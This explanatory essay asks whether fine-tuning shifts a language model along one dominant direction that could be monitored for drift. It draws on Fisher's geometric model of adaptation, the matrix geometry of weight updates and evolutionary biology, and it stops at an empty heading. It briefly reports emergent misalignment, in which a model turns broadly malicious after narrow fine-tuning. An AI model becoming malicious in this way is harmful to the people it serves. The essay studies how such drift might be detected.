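# Does fine-tuning move a model along one dominant direction? Fisher's geometric model and the detection of drift

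## The question and the terms it needs

In 1930, the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his geometric model, a mathematical model of how organisms adapt. It treats an organism as a point in a space of many traits and a mutation as a random step from that point. Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already works, usually to give it a new skill or manner. People sometimes argue that because Fisher's model predicts adaptation along one dominant axis, and fine-tuning is a kind of adaptation, a fine-tuned network should shift along one direction that could be monitored.

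The opening premise is doubtful, because Fisher's geometric model in its standard form treats all directions alike. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, and that would be useful. If harmful changes ran along one known direction, a person checking a model could measure movement along it without guessing which questions would reveal the harm. But "one direction" has at least five meanings in this discussion, and the claim can be true in some of these senses and false in others.

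### Organisms, traits and the optimum

A phenotype is the set of an organism's characteristics, such as body size or beak depth. The genotype is the inherited material behind them. A mutation is a change in the genotype, and may alter one characteristic or many. Fitness is, roughly, reproductive success, which combines survival and fertility in one number. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019) notes that biologists use several subtly different definitions of fitness.

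Nichol and colleagues describe Fisher's model as one that represents an organism by its phenotype, without its genotype. The phenotype is a list of continuous, independent traits, and a mutation is a vector added to that list, which can change every trait at once. The model represents the environment only by an optimum, the single best combination of traits, and fitness falls with distance from it. Parks, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, describe the result as a smooth landscape with one peak. With two traits, one can draw a circle centered on the optimum that passes through the organism. Any mutation that moves the organism inside the circle is an improvement. A mutation that is too large can overshoot the optimum and move the organism outside the circle on the far side.

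The model also needs a rule for which way mutations point. The classical version is isotropic, meaning that mutations are equally likely to point in any direction. *Carry‐over effects and fitness trade‐offs in marine life histories* builds on that version and assumes that the effects of random mutations are unbiased across the whole trait space, so no trait or combination of traits is more likely to change than another.

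### Networks, weights and activations

An artificial neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the network as small processing units joined by connections, and calls the strength of each connection a "weight". During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between a question and its answer. They change from one question to the next, while the model's weights stay the same.

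A language model stores most of its weights in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each layer works largely by multiplying its incoming activations by these matrices. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) examined 168 matrices in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion weights, and up to 252 in the larger Qwen3-8B.

Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large collection of writing. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. The weight update, written ΔW, is a weight matrix after fine-tuning minus the same matrix before fine-tuning.

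In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies example questions with answers, and training makes those answers more probable. Altaf's SFT runs used 10,000 instructions with answers, and training penalized only errors in the answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring rule or another model rates them, and training makes the better-rated attempts more likely. GRPO, a common variant, compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same prompt.

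Both methods normally rely on gradients: for every weight, the algorithm calculates which way to nudge it in order to do better. This is the plainest difference from Fisher's picture, in which mutations are blind. (Evolution strategies come closer to it. They perturb the weights at random, score the results and average the perturbations according to their scores.)

The comparison with evolution still has a serious basis. In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) treat a network's weights as its genetic code and its loss, the number that measures its errors, as the opposite of fitness, so that lower loss means higher fitness. A trained network given a new task is then like a well-adapted organism whose environment has just changed. In both cases the search begins from an unusually good starting point, so Kucharavy et al. expect most nearby changes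 to be neutral or harmful.

I think the analogy leaves one thing loose, though, and a good deal of confusion gets in through the gap.

Fisher's model represents an organism as a point in a space of traits, and it can treat genotype and phenotype as the same thing. In a network, the weights correspond to the genotype and the behaviour to the phenotype, and the network's computation connects the two. A "direction" of change may therefore lie in the weights or in the activations, and a direction in one is not a direction in the other.

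### The singular directions of a matrix

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of pieces. Each piece takes one direction of input to one direction of output and scales it by a fixed factor, the singular value. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest. The input directions of different pieces are perpendicular, and so are the output directions.

Take a tiny weight update ΔW with rows (4, 0) and (3, 5). Given activations (x, y), it adds (4x, 3x + 5y) to what the layer produced before fine-tuning. The input (1, 1) gives (4, 8), which is 6.32 times as long as the input. The input (1, −1) gives (4, −2), which is 3.16 times as long. These two factors are the singular values: no input direction gets a larger stretch than 6.32 or a smaller one than 3.16. The update is the sum of two pieces:

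- a strong piece with rows (2, 2) and (4, 4);
- a weak piece with rows (2, −2) and (−1, 1).

The strong piece turns every input into a multiple of (1, 2). A matrix whose outputs all lie along one direction has rank 1, and the strongest piece of an update is its rank-1 component. Researchers usually measure a piece's share of the update by adding up its squared entries and dividing by the same sum for the whole update. The sum is 40 for the strong piece and 50 for the whole update, so the strong piece accounts for four fifths of the update.

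To see what the strongest piece of the update does, one can add it alone to the original model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) first scales this rank-1 component up to the size of the full update, which in the small example means multiplying it by about 1.12. A real matrix has hundreds or thousands of pieces, and how concentrated it looks depends on the measure.

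### Five readings of the claim

(a) *The net change is one vector.* If a model's weights are written as one long list, the model is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Fine-tuning moves that point, and a single vector joins the start to the finish. The same is true of any change to the weights, including random scrambling, so this vector is not evidence that fine-tuning follows one dominant direction.

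(b) *The path of training is nearly straight.* Copies of the model saved during training lie close to the line from start to finish. Someone who walks three kilometres east and then four north ends up five kilometres away on a single bearing, which satisfies (a) but not (b).

(c) *Each matrix's update is close to rank 1.* Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, assert specific versions of (b) and (c) for reinforcement learning. By "Rank-1 Dominance" they mean that the strongest piece of the update accounts for nearly all of the gain in reasoning, not necessarily for nearly all of the update's size. Their "Rank-1 Linear Dynamics" concerns the path of that piece, not the path of the full set of weights.

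(d) *Different fine-tunes move along shared directions.* *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a broad version of this claim, that networks trained on different and even unrelated data often share a low-rank subspace in each layer. A subspace is a set of directions and all their mixtures, so networks could share one with a dozen dimensions and still have no single axis in common.

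(e) *One direction in activations carries the change in behaviour.* Many researchers hold that a network represents high-level concepts, such as honesty, as roughly straight directions in its activations. A persona vector is such a direction for a character trait. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a model that turns broadly malicious after training on insecure code does so because fine-tuning "shifts it along the 'evil' persona direction".

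These readings are easy to confuse. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reports a suggestion from earlier work that "fine-tuning shifts model weights along linear directions", but the example in its next sentence is a direction in the activations. That example concerns reading (e) and settles nothing about (b), (c) or (d).

The readings can differ greatly. Suppose that a model has 200 matrices and fine-tuning changes each one by an update of exactly rank 1. Reading (c) is then true, but the model has 200 separate strong directions, one for each matrix. Many of them are not comparable because they belong to the inputs and outputs of different layers. Monitoring one direction gives information about only one matrix.

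Now suppose that half of the matrices change during the first half of training and the other half during the second. Every update stays at rank 1, but the path of the whole model turns 90 degrees midway, so (b) fails. A second fine-tune of the same model might use 200 quite different directions, and then (d) would fail too. Conversely, all the weights could move at steady rates towards an update with no dominant piece in any matrix. The path would then be perfectly straight, but (c) would be false.

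(c) and (e) are connected, but only locally. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) write the change in a layer's output as ΔW multiplied by the incoming activations. If ΔW has rank 1, fine-tuning can change that output for a given input along only one direction, by an amount that depends on the input. Zhong and Raghunathan study such directions because developers often release a model's weights without its training data, and computing ΔW requires only the weights before and after fine-tuning.

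Rank-1 updates to individual matrices may or may not shift the whole model's activations in one direction. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its outputs to a shared vector of activations called the residual stream. Only two of the seven matrices that Altaf measured in each layer write to it directly, or 48 of the 168 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. If the directions they write line up, many rank-1 updates could produce one strong shift in the activations, but those directions could also differ widely. Diffuse changes across many matrices could still add up to a shift along one activation direction, in which case (e) would hold without (c).

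### Two confusions of name

Genetic drift is the random change in how common different gene variants are in a population. Kucharavy and colleagues give the example of a useful mutation, one that helps deer digest grass, being lost because a forest fire happens to kill the deer that carry it. Drift in a model is an unintended change in its capabilities or safety behaviour caused by further training. An example is emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

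Genetic drift and drift in a model have little in common beyond the word. Genetic drift is by definition due to chance, and it requires a population. A single model can drift, and the cause may be systematic, such as something in the training data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean a measured shift of a model's activations along persona vectors, relative to the model before fine-tuning, whether or not the shift is due to chance.

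The other confusion comes from Fisher's name, because the geometric model and the Fisher information matrix both go back to Ronald Fisher. The matrix comes from statistics and, unlike the geometric model, involves no traits, mutations or optimum. For a neural network, it has a row and a column for every weight, and it describes how strongly small changes in the weights alter the network's output probabilities. A tiny step changes the outputs a great deal in some directions, while the weights can move a long way in others with hardly any effect.

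Work on fine-tuning often uses this matrix. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) uses it to identify the directions to which a model's safety behaviour is sensitive, and "Fisher geometry" in *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) also means the geometry of this matrix. In *Fisher-Guided Progressive Parameter Selection for Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), "Fisher structural drift" refers to changes in the Fisher information itself during training. Neither "Fisher" nor "drift" has its population-genetics meaning in that phrase.

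The Fisher information matrix ranks directions by their effect, but the standard version of Fisher's geometric model gives no grounds for ranking them. Confusing the two can lead readers to apply a correct claim about the matrix's dominant "Fisher directions" to the model of adaptation, where it can be wrong.

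## What Fisher's model says about the size and direction of steps

Fisher described his geometric model in about a page of a 1930 book. Tenaillon (2014), in *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*, explains that Fisher used it to support a single conclusion, that organisms adapt in small steps, through mutations of very small effect. Fisher drew no conclusion about the direction of those steps, but we can work one out from the same assumptions.

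Fisher's illustration was a microscope that is already in focus. If someone shifts or twists the lenses at random, or alters their curvature or polish, a large change will almost certainly blur the image. But the focus is never quite perfect, so a change much smaller than any the maker or user would make on purpose has an almost even chance of sharpening the image.

### How likely a random step is to help

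Call the organism's distance from the optimum z, the length of a mutation r and the number of traits n. Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the straight line to the optimum, so that a mutation with θ = 0 points directly at it. By the law of cosines, the squared distance after the mutation is

z² − 2zr cos θ + r².

The mutation helps if this squared distance is less than z², which requires cos θ to be greater than r/(2z). A longer step therefore has to point more directly at the optimum. Once r reaches 2z, even a step straight toward the optimum overshoots too far to help.

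With three traits, cos θ is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1, and the chance of helping is ½(1 − r/2z). This is the formula Fisher gave. (*Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* (2021) arrives at the slightly higher ½(1 − 3r/8z), because its calculation compares volumes and so averages over all steps up to length r. Fisher's steps all have length exactly r.)

With more traits, a random direction is less likely to be anywhere near the right one. The squared cosines of the angles between a step and n perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and a typical cosine is about 1/√n in size. For 100 traits that is 0.1. When n is large, √n cos θ follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 almost exactly. The simulations in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity* already show a very good match at n = 10. Multiplying both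 sides of the condition by √n turns it into √n cos θ > r√n/2z, and so

chance that the step helps ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normal variable of this kind falls below x.

For an organism with 100 traits at distance 1 from the optimum, the expression in brackets is simply 5r. The results are:

| Step length r | 5r | Chance that the step helps | Distance lost for each unit gained |
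|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 31% | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 16% | 13 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2% | 236 |

The last column gives the total distance lost through harmful steps divided by the total distance gained through helpful ones, across all random steps of the given length. Fisher calculated similar ratios. As steps get longer, the ratio rises much faster than the chance of helping falls, because long steps that help tend to help only a little.

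Fisher measured the size of a step against a standard magnitude of 2z/√n, where z is the distance to the optimum and n is the number of traits. In this example it is 0.2. The standard magnitude shrinks as the organism gets closer to the optimum, so a step of length 0.1 helps 31% of the time at distance 1 but only 2% of the time at distance 0.25. It also shrinks as the number of traits grows, so at distance 1 a step of length 0.4 has a 40% chance of helping an organism with three traits, but only a 2% chance of helping one with a hundred.

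### Which helpful steps spread

As Nichol and colleagues point out, Fisher did not discuss how common mutations of each size are. He also left out what happens to a helpful mutation after it appears.

A new mutation starts in one individual, and even helpful mutations usually disappear by chance before they can spread. If a mutation raises fitness by a small fraction s, its chance of spreading to the whole population, or becoming fixed, is about 2s. A mutation with a 1% advantage therefore disappears about 98 times out of 100. In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura combined this fact with Fisher's model and concluded that adaptation typically uses mutations of intermediate size, because small mutations are more likely to help but helpful large ones are more likely to spread (Orr 1999, *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*). In the example with 100 traits, if all lengths are equally common,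 the mutations most likely to help and then spread have a length of about 0.12. Fewer than 30% of mutations of that length help.

Kimura's calculation covers one step from one starting point, but a population usually needs many steps to reach the optimum. Each successful mutation brings it closer and so reduces the size of the mutations that can help next. In 1998 Orr analyzed the steps over whole walks to the optimum and found that the sizes of fixed mutations follow a nearly exponential distribution, with many small ones and a few large ones.

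This pattern depends little on the details. In simulations with 25 traits, Orr drew mutation lengths from an exponential distribution whose mean was a tenth of the initial distance to the optimum. The lengths of the fixed mutations were nearly exponentially distributed whether the population had gone 75%, 90% or 95% of the way. A distribution with the same mean but even more tiny mutations gave the same result. Orr (2002), in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, adds that the average length falls by a nearly constant proportion from one fixed mutation to the next, and that the largest fixed mutation is bigger than Fisher's or Kimura's analysis had suggested.

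The model therefore predicts mostly small steps, with a few sizeable ones that come mostly early in the walk. This fits the genetic evidence better than Fisher's original conclusion did. Orr cites crosses between maize and its wild ancestor, teosinte. The two plants look profoundly different, yet the differences involve as few as five regions of the genome.

The exponential pattern also assumes that the environment changes once and then stays constant. *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum* (Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp, 2014) examines an optimum that moves steadily. Most steps that became fixed in the population were of intermediate size, and organisms with more traits adapted through larger steps, whereas the usual prediction is smaller ones.

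When the optimum is fixed, a population with more traits approaches it more slowly. Orr calculated this slowdown in 2000 for mutations whose length stays the same as n grows, and called it the "cost of complexity", where complexity means only the number of independent traits. As n grows, a smaller share of mutations is beneficial. The beneficial ones also bring smaller gains, so they are less likely to spread, and the population advances less each time one does.

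Extra traits slow adaptation mainly because helpful mutations bring smaller gains. For mutations of length 0.1 at distance 1 from the optimum, going from 25 traits to 100 lowers the chance that a mutation helps only from 40% to 31%, but the population approaches the optimum about six times more slowly under the rate formula in *Fisher’s geometric model and the cost of complexity*. The mutation length that gives the fastest progress falls by half, from just under 0.4 to just under 0.2.

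Tenaillon reports that when helpful mutations are very rare, each one that spreads removes, on average, a fraction 4/n of the remaining shortfall in log fitness. With n = 100 traits, that is 4%, and halving the shortfall takes about 17 such mutations.

### Where the steps point

None of these results depends on a favoured direction. In *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes*, Wahl and Campos (2023) give the modern form of the isotropic assumption, in which the changes to the separate traits are independent draws from one normal distribution and fitness falls off equally along every axis. Rotating the axes of such a model changes none of its predictions, so the model has no dominant axis of its own.

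There is one special line, though, which runs from the organism to the optimum. Helpful mutations follow it only very loosely. Orr shows that a random mutation of length r changes any single trait by √(2/π) × r/√n on average, ignoring the sign. Since all axes are equivalent, the same formula applies to movement along the line to the optimum. A very short step helps whenever it has any component towards the optimum, so the average cosine of tiny helpful steps is

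√(2/πn).

For 100 traits, this is 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of about 85 degrees. The organism gets closer to the optimum by 8% of the step's length, and nearly all of the movement is sideways.

Longer steps must point more directly at the optimum to help at all, but the difference is modest. For helpful steps of length 0.1 taken at distance 1 from the optimum, the average cosine corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees between the step and the direction to the optimum. Weighting each step by its chance of spreading through the population lowers the angle to 81 degrees.

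The steps do not line up with each other either. Two tiny helpful mutations from the same starting point both point slightly towards the optimum, but their sideways parts are unrelated. The average cosine between the two mutations is 0.08 squared, or about 0.006, so they are nearly perpendicular.

The walk still reaches the optimum because fitness depends on the total distance from it. When a sideways step introduces errors in other traits, later mutations can improve fitness by correcting them. Once a population has closed 90% of the initial distance, the geometry requires its net change to point within 6 degrees of the optimum, although the individual steps missed it by about 80 degrees.

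Any process that ends near the optimum would produce this agreement, whatever steps it took, so the agreement is no better evidence of a dominant axis than the single vector from start to finish, which is reading (a).

(Strictly, a finite population never settles exactly on the optimum, because chance keeps fixing slightly harmful mutations. In the usual version of the model, according to Tenaillon, each trait contributes an equal share of about 1/4N to the resulting loss of log fitness, where N is the population size. The leftover error has no favoured axis.)

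If the environment changes again and moves the optimum, the population will again end up near it, and its net change will again point toward it. The new direction need not be related to the old one, and if it isn't, even a very precise measurement of the first adaptation would reveal almost nothing about the direction of the second. Watanabe (2022), in *Detecting (non)parallel evolution in multidimensional spaces*, explains that if evolutionary paths have no preferred direction, the angle between two independent paths is concentrated around 90 degrees, and more tightly so in spaces with more dimensions. With 100 traits, about 95% of such pairs would be between 79 and 101 degrees apart.

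The isotropic model thus predicts mostly small steps and no preferred axis.

### The line to the optimum as a candidate axis

A defender of the dominant axis could reply that the line to the optimum is such an axis. Individual mutations scatter widely around the line, but the accumulated change does follow it, and the proposal is to monitor accumulated change rather than individual mutations.

Fisher's model gives some support to the idea of one dominant direction, because a path made of enough tiny steps is nearly straight. The small forward movements add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the sideways movements partly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of that number. For a population with 100 traits that keeps every helpful mutation and has closed half the distance to the optimum, a rough calculation puts the net change about 30 degrees off the direct line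 for steps of length 0.1, 18 degrees for steps of 0.01, and 2 degrees for steps of 0.0001. A gradient method on the same landscape would stay on the line from the beginning, because the steepest way up always points at the optimum. Kimura's correction limits how far this applies to organisms, since the tiny mutations that would give the straightest path are also the most likely to disappear by chance.

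Work by Matuszewski and colleagues seems to provide further support. They show that one can always rewrite their model, even with correlated traits, so that selection is isotropic and the optimum moves along a single dimension. When mutation is also isotropic, the fixed steps are distributed symmetrically around that dimension. In their simulations with two traits, the sideways deviations form a bell curve centred on zero.

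But the single dimension in this result is the direction in which the environment changes, and the modeller has to supply it. The rewriting works because the modeller can always rotate the coordinates so that the first axis lies along a given line. A second environmental change in another direction would need a different rotation. To know the axis before adaptation, the modeller would have to know where the new optimum would be. Afterwards, the modeller could infer the axis from the net change, but this would show only where that particular population had gone.

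Applied to fine-tuning, the same reasoning would at best give one line for each training objective, and that line would be in behaviour, not in the weights. It gives no reason to expect two harmful fine-tunes to share a line, or a harmless one to follow a different line.

A population can still move repeatedly along one axis if the environment keeps changing in similar ways. Successive optima would then lie in similar directions, and the population would adapt toward them. Fisher's model doesn't explain this similarity, which would come from the environment, because the model takes the position of the optimum as given.

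A limited supply of mutations can make a population reuse the same steps, but those steps need not favor one direction. Wahl and Campos also study a version of the model in which only a fixed set of mutations is available, so the same few vectors have to serve in every new environment. This is realistic in some cases, such as antibiotic resistance, where biologists know of a handful of mutations that protect bacteria. Wahl and Campos draw the vectors at random from all directions, so the set has no built-in axis, and with many traits its members would usually be close to perpendicular. The limit makes a population that is heading for extinction less likely to save itself by evolving, though its chances approach those in the standard model as the set grows.

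### How well the predictions fit data on mutations

Experiments support the prediction that badly adapted organisms have more beneficial mutations available. Tenaillon cites work on viruses that infect bacteria, in which researchers found that as many as 20% of mutations were beneficial in strains of extremely low fitness but detected no beneficial mutations in strains of high fitness. In *Fisher's geometric model predicts the effects of random mutations when tested in the wild*, Stearns and Fenster (2016) used chemicals to induce mutations in 19 lines of the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* and planted them outdoors beside the unmutated originals at two sites in the eastern United States. Again, mutations were more likely to be beneficial in the less fit lines.

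The model also predicts diminishing returns, meaning that a beneficial mutation increases fitness less in an organism that already carries another. Schoustra, Hwang and colleagues (2016), in *Diminishing-returns epistasis among random beneficial mutations in a multicellular fungus*, derived predictions about this effect from Fisher's model and found it in a mould, using 108 strains that each carried a beneficial mutation. According to Tenaillon, the fitness effects of single mutations introduced experimentally into a gene, a virus or a bacterium generally have the skewed distribution expected under the model.

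Estimates of n are much less reassuring. Methods based on the full range of mutation effects give about 0.5 for bacteria, 1 for yeast and 3 for a nematode worm. Studies of beneficial mutations give about 3 for one bacterium and 9 or 26 for another, *E. coli*, depending on the study. For two viruses, a method based on the fitness at which populations level off gives 10 and 40. These estimates imply that a virus has more independent traits than a worm, which is hard to believe.

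Tenaillon suggests that the very low figures may reflect how many traits a typical mutation affects, rather than how many traits the organism has. The methods that produce them assume that every mutation affects every trait, which may be wrong. This is a better interpretation than concluding that the organism has only one trait, and therefore only one axis to move along. Large-scale genetic studies suggest that only a few mutations affect many traits, although biologists still dispute how to measure this. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* accordingly uses a version of the model with separate numbers for the traits an organism has and the traits a mutation changes.

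Even when n is modest, helpful steps point well away from the optimum. Schneemann, De Sanctis and Welch (2024), in *Fisher’s Geometric Model as a Tool to Study Speciation*, estimate n at about 9 from hybrids between species of sunfish. They compared how well the eggs hatched when a given species supplied the mother and when it supplied the father. The model predicts a smaller difference when there are more traits. With nine traits, a tiny helpful mutation would point roughly 75 degrees away from the direction of the optimum. Schneemann and her co-authors do not treat n as a literal count of traits, and they warn that data can match the model's predictions without having been produced by the process it describes. Several other models of fitness make very similar predictions.

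That warning applies especially to direction, because almost all of these tests measure fitness, which in the isotropic model depends only on distance from the optimum. Two mutations that lower fitness by the same amount may point in completely different directions. The evidence therefore supports the model's predictions about the effects of mutations much better than its assumption that all directions are alike. Tenaillon describes a calculation in which a model with very unequal axes produces nearly the same spread of fitness effects as an isotropic one with far fewer traits.

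## Why organisms can still adapt along a few axes

In real organisms, unlike in the isotropic model, mutations can change some combinations of traits much more than others, and a change of a given size may reduce fitness much more in one direction than in another. Either difference can make adaptation run mostly along a few axes, though neither guarantees it.

### Unequal mutation and unequal selection

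Mutations that lengthen an animal's front legs may also tend to lengthen its hind legs. Biologists describe such tendencies with the mutation matrix, M, which has one row and one column for each trait. The diagonal entries are the variances of the mutations' effects on each trait. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when mutations tend to change two traits in the same direction. In the isotropic model, all the variances are equal and all the covariances are zero.

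If M for the two legs has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), the variance of mutations is 9 in the direction where both legs lengthen or shorten together. The variance is 1 in the perpendicular direction, where one leg lengthens as the other shortens. A typical mutation therefore moves about three times as far in the first direction as in the second. These two directions are the eigenvectors of M, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. The leading eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue.

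Selection can also be stronger in some directions than in others. If an animal does well with either long or short legs, provided they match, the fitness landscape has a ridge, and moving along it reduces fitness much less than moving off it.

Matuszewski and colleagues found that whether adaptation follows M or the ridge depends on how fast the environment changes. In their simulations with two traits, the optimum moved along one trait, while the ridge or the leading eigenvector of M lay at 45 degrees to it. When the optimum moved slowly, the steps that became fixed lined up with the ridge, and the shape of M hardly mattered. When it moved fast, they lined up with the leading eigenvector of M. If the ridge and M biased the steps in opposite directions, their effects cancelled at an intermediate speed.

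The explanation lies in which mutations can help. A population that keeps up with a slow optimum stays close to it, so only very small mutations are beneficial. Very small mutations are about equally common in every direction even when M is elongated, because a bell-shaped distribution is nearly flat at its centre. That leaves the landscape to decide. A population that has fallen far behind benefits from almost any mutation with some component towards the optimum, so it mostly takes what M supplies. (This is a dangerous situation to be in. When Matuszewski and his co-authors simulated every individual, the populations facing the fastest change died out.)

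### Lines of least resistance

Populations also adapt by using inherited variation they already have. The G matrix describes this variation as M describes new mutations, and biologists call its leading eigenvector g_max. According to *Population Divergence along a Genetic Line of Least Resistance*, Dolph Schluter's work on stickleback fish gave one of the first indications that G can influence the direction of evolution. Schluter suggested in 1996 that populations in the early stages of diverging tend to evolve close to g_max, the "line of least resistance", even when another direction would improve fitness faster.

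In the standard equation for such changes, a population's response is G multiplied by the direction of selection. Suppose G for the two legs also has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and selection favours longer front legs only. The response is then proportional to (5, 4), so the hind legs lengthen almost as much, and the population moves at 39 degrees to the favoured direction. If selection favours longer legs all round, the population moves straight along g_max. If it favours longer front legs and shorter hind legs, the population moves in that direction, but nine times more slowly. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* makes the same point, that a small angle between g_max and the fitness landscape can speed adaptation up, while a large one can slow it or block it entirely.

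Several studies have found the alignment that Schluter described. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* reports that populations diverged in nearly the same direction as their ancestors' g_max. Most tests compare divergence with a single estimate of G, even though G itself evolves. *Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* instead compares divergence among *Anolis* lizards with axes of genetic variation that the species share.

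However, populations that change purely by chance also spread furthest along the axes where mutations vary most, so this alignment is weaker evidence of a constraint on adaptation than it looks. The wings of fly species, for example, differ most in the directions in which mutations vary most, but if wing shape had simply followed these lines of least resistance, it should have evolved orders of magnitude faster than it did.

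In *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, Cai (2026) proposes an explanation in which selection acts only on wing size. Cai simulated 20 populations for 20,000 generations, using an M matrix measured in fruit flies. The 24 shape traits still diverged in line with their mutational variance, because the same mutations affect size and shape. Strong selection on size made this divergence about a hundred times slower than it was without selection. Data from real flies fit this explanation, because wing size has less inherited variation relative to the supply of new mutations than any of the 24 shape traits.

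But the simulated alignment also appeared when Cai applied selection to a shape trait instead of size, so we can't tell which trait selection acted on even from a close match between M and the direction of divergence.

### Counting effective dimensions

To say how far a few axes dominate, biologists calculate an effective dimension from the eigenvalues λ of a matrix such as M or G. A common formula is

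effective dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²).

Le Nagard, Chao and Tenaillon (2011), in *The emergence of complexity and restricted pleiotropy in adapting networks*, write it as P/(1 + CV²), where P is the number of axes and CV is the standard deviation of the eigenvalues divided by their mean. The two forms are equivalent. For the legs, with eigenvalues 9 and 1, the result is 100/82, or about 1.2. Two equal eigenvalues would give 2.

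*Diversity in nonlinear responses to soil moisture shapes evolutionary constraints in Brachypodium* uses a simpler measure, the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one, which gives 1.1 for the legs. The two measures can differ more when there are many weak axes. With one eigenvalue of 9 and nine eigenvalues of 1, the strongest axis accounts for half of the variance, and the effective dimension is 3.6 by the first formula and 2 by the second.

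Fly wings come close to having a dominant axis. Using the first formula, Cai obtains an effective dimension of 1.80 for M, whose leading eigenvector is mostly size. The effective dimension of G is higher, and Cai's simulations suggest that this is because selection on size removes inherited variation along the same axis where mutations supply the most. The direction in which mutations vary most can therefore be less prominent in the variation a population carries.

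Some published numbers called effective dimensions measure something else. The estimates for two viruses based on the fitness at which populations level off are an example. Tenaillon, Silander and colleagues (2007), in *Quantifying Organismal Complexity using a Population Genetic Approach*, put them at about 45 and 10. In the version of the model that they fitted, a population of effective size N levels off at a fraction

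(1 − 1/(2N − 1))ⁿ

of the highest possible fitness, where n is the number of traits. With N = 15, that is 21% for 45 traits and 70% for 10.

Tenaillon and colleagues show that this level stays the same even if selection is much stronger on some traits than on others. This makes the estimate robust, but each selected trait counts equally, however unequal the axes are, so a figure of 45 is no evidence against a dominant axis.

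### Axes that evolution itself produces

So far we have taken M as given. The biophysicist Kunihiko Kaneko and his colleagues argue that evolution itself produces dominant axes. *Formation of Dominant Mode by Evolution in Biological Systems* (Furusawa and Kaneko, 2017) assumes that the processes inside a cell are complex and noisy, and that states of high fitness are rare. A cell in a high-fitness state needs to return to it after most disturbances, or noise would soon lower its fitness. But if the cell resisted change equally in every direction, mutations could hardly improve it. The cell therefore stays easy to change in the direction in which it has been evolving, and becomes more resistant to change in the others.

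A marble in a long, shallow gutter behaves similarly. If the sides resist a push ten times as strongly as the gently curved floor does, a steady push at 45 degrees moves the marble ten times as far along the gutter as across it, so its displacement is within 6 degrees of the gutter's direction. Pushes from many angles therefore move the marble along nearly the same line, and it makes little difference whether a push represents a mutation, a change in the surroundings or noise. The marble also rolls back more slowly along the gutter than down its sides.

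Furusawa and Kaneko tested the idea on simulated cells containing 1,000 kinds of chemicals, which turn nutrients into one another and into the means of growth. Mutations rewired the reactions, and the fastest-growing cells produced the next generation. The researchers then changed the mix of nutrients at random. In cells with unevolved, random networks, the chemical concentrations scattered without any clear structure. After evolution they lay near a single curve that tracked the growth rate. The first principal component, which is the direction of greatest spread in the data, accounted for 74% of the variation. Mutations and noise moved the cells along the same curve. (The mix had only ten nutrients, so there were at most nine independent ways to change it.)

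Sato and Kaneko (2019), in *Evolutionary dimension reduction in phenotypic space*, examined the stiffness of similar cells directly. They calculated the matrix that converts a small, lasting push into the resulting shift in all the concentrations, and decomposed it into its singular directions. As the cells evolved, one singular value became much larger than the others, so the concentrations shifted much more easily in one direction than in any other. Position along this axis also came to predict fitness closely.

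The first principal component's share of the variance in changes caused by mutations rose from less than 0.3% to just over 4%, so more than 90% of the variance still lay in other directions. By this figure, a typical mutation would point about 78 degrees away from the component's axis. The abstract's statement that changes became "mainly restricted to a one-dimensional subspace" is therefore easy to misread.

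Both findings can be true because, when there are many directions, one can stand out from every other and still account for little of the total change. Suppose that pushes come equally from all sides in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and that one direction is ten times as easy to move in as each of the others. Movement along that direction then has 100 times the variance of movement along any other, but only 9% of the total variance. To account for half, the direction would have to be about 32 times as easy to move in.

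Selection can concentrate the change further, since in these cells it favours mutations that move them along the axis in the direction that increases fitness. Sato and Kaneko moved evolved cells to an environment with five completely different nutrients and followed 20 separate lineages. These lineages took similar paths, whereas those that started from a random network had spread apart in directions that did not affect fitness. The evolved cells also reached a given growth rate in 20% fewer generations than cells with random networks.

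However, the cells stopped using the old axis as their softest direction changed. After about 15% of the time the cells took to reach a benchmark growth rate, this direction was already as close to its final orientation as to its original one, and by the end it was nearly perpendicular to the original. The old axis would have been a reasonable guide only to the start of the adaptation.

### Measurements in bacteria

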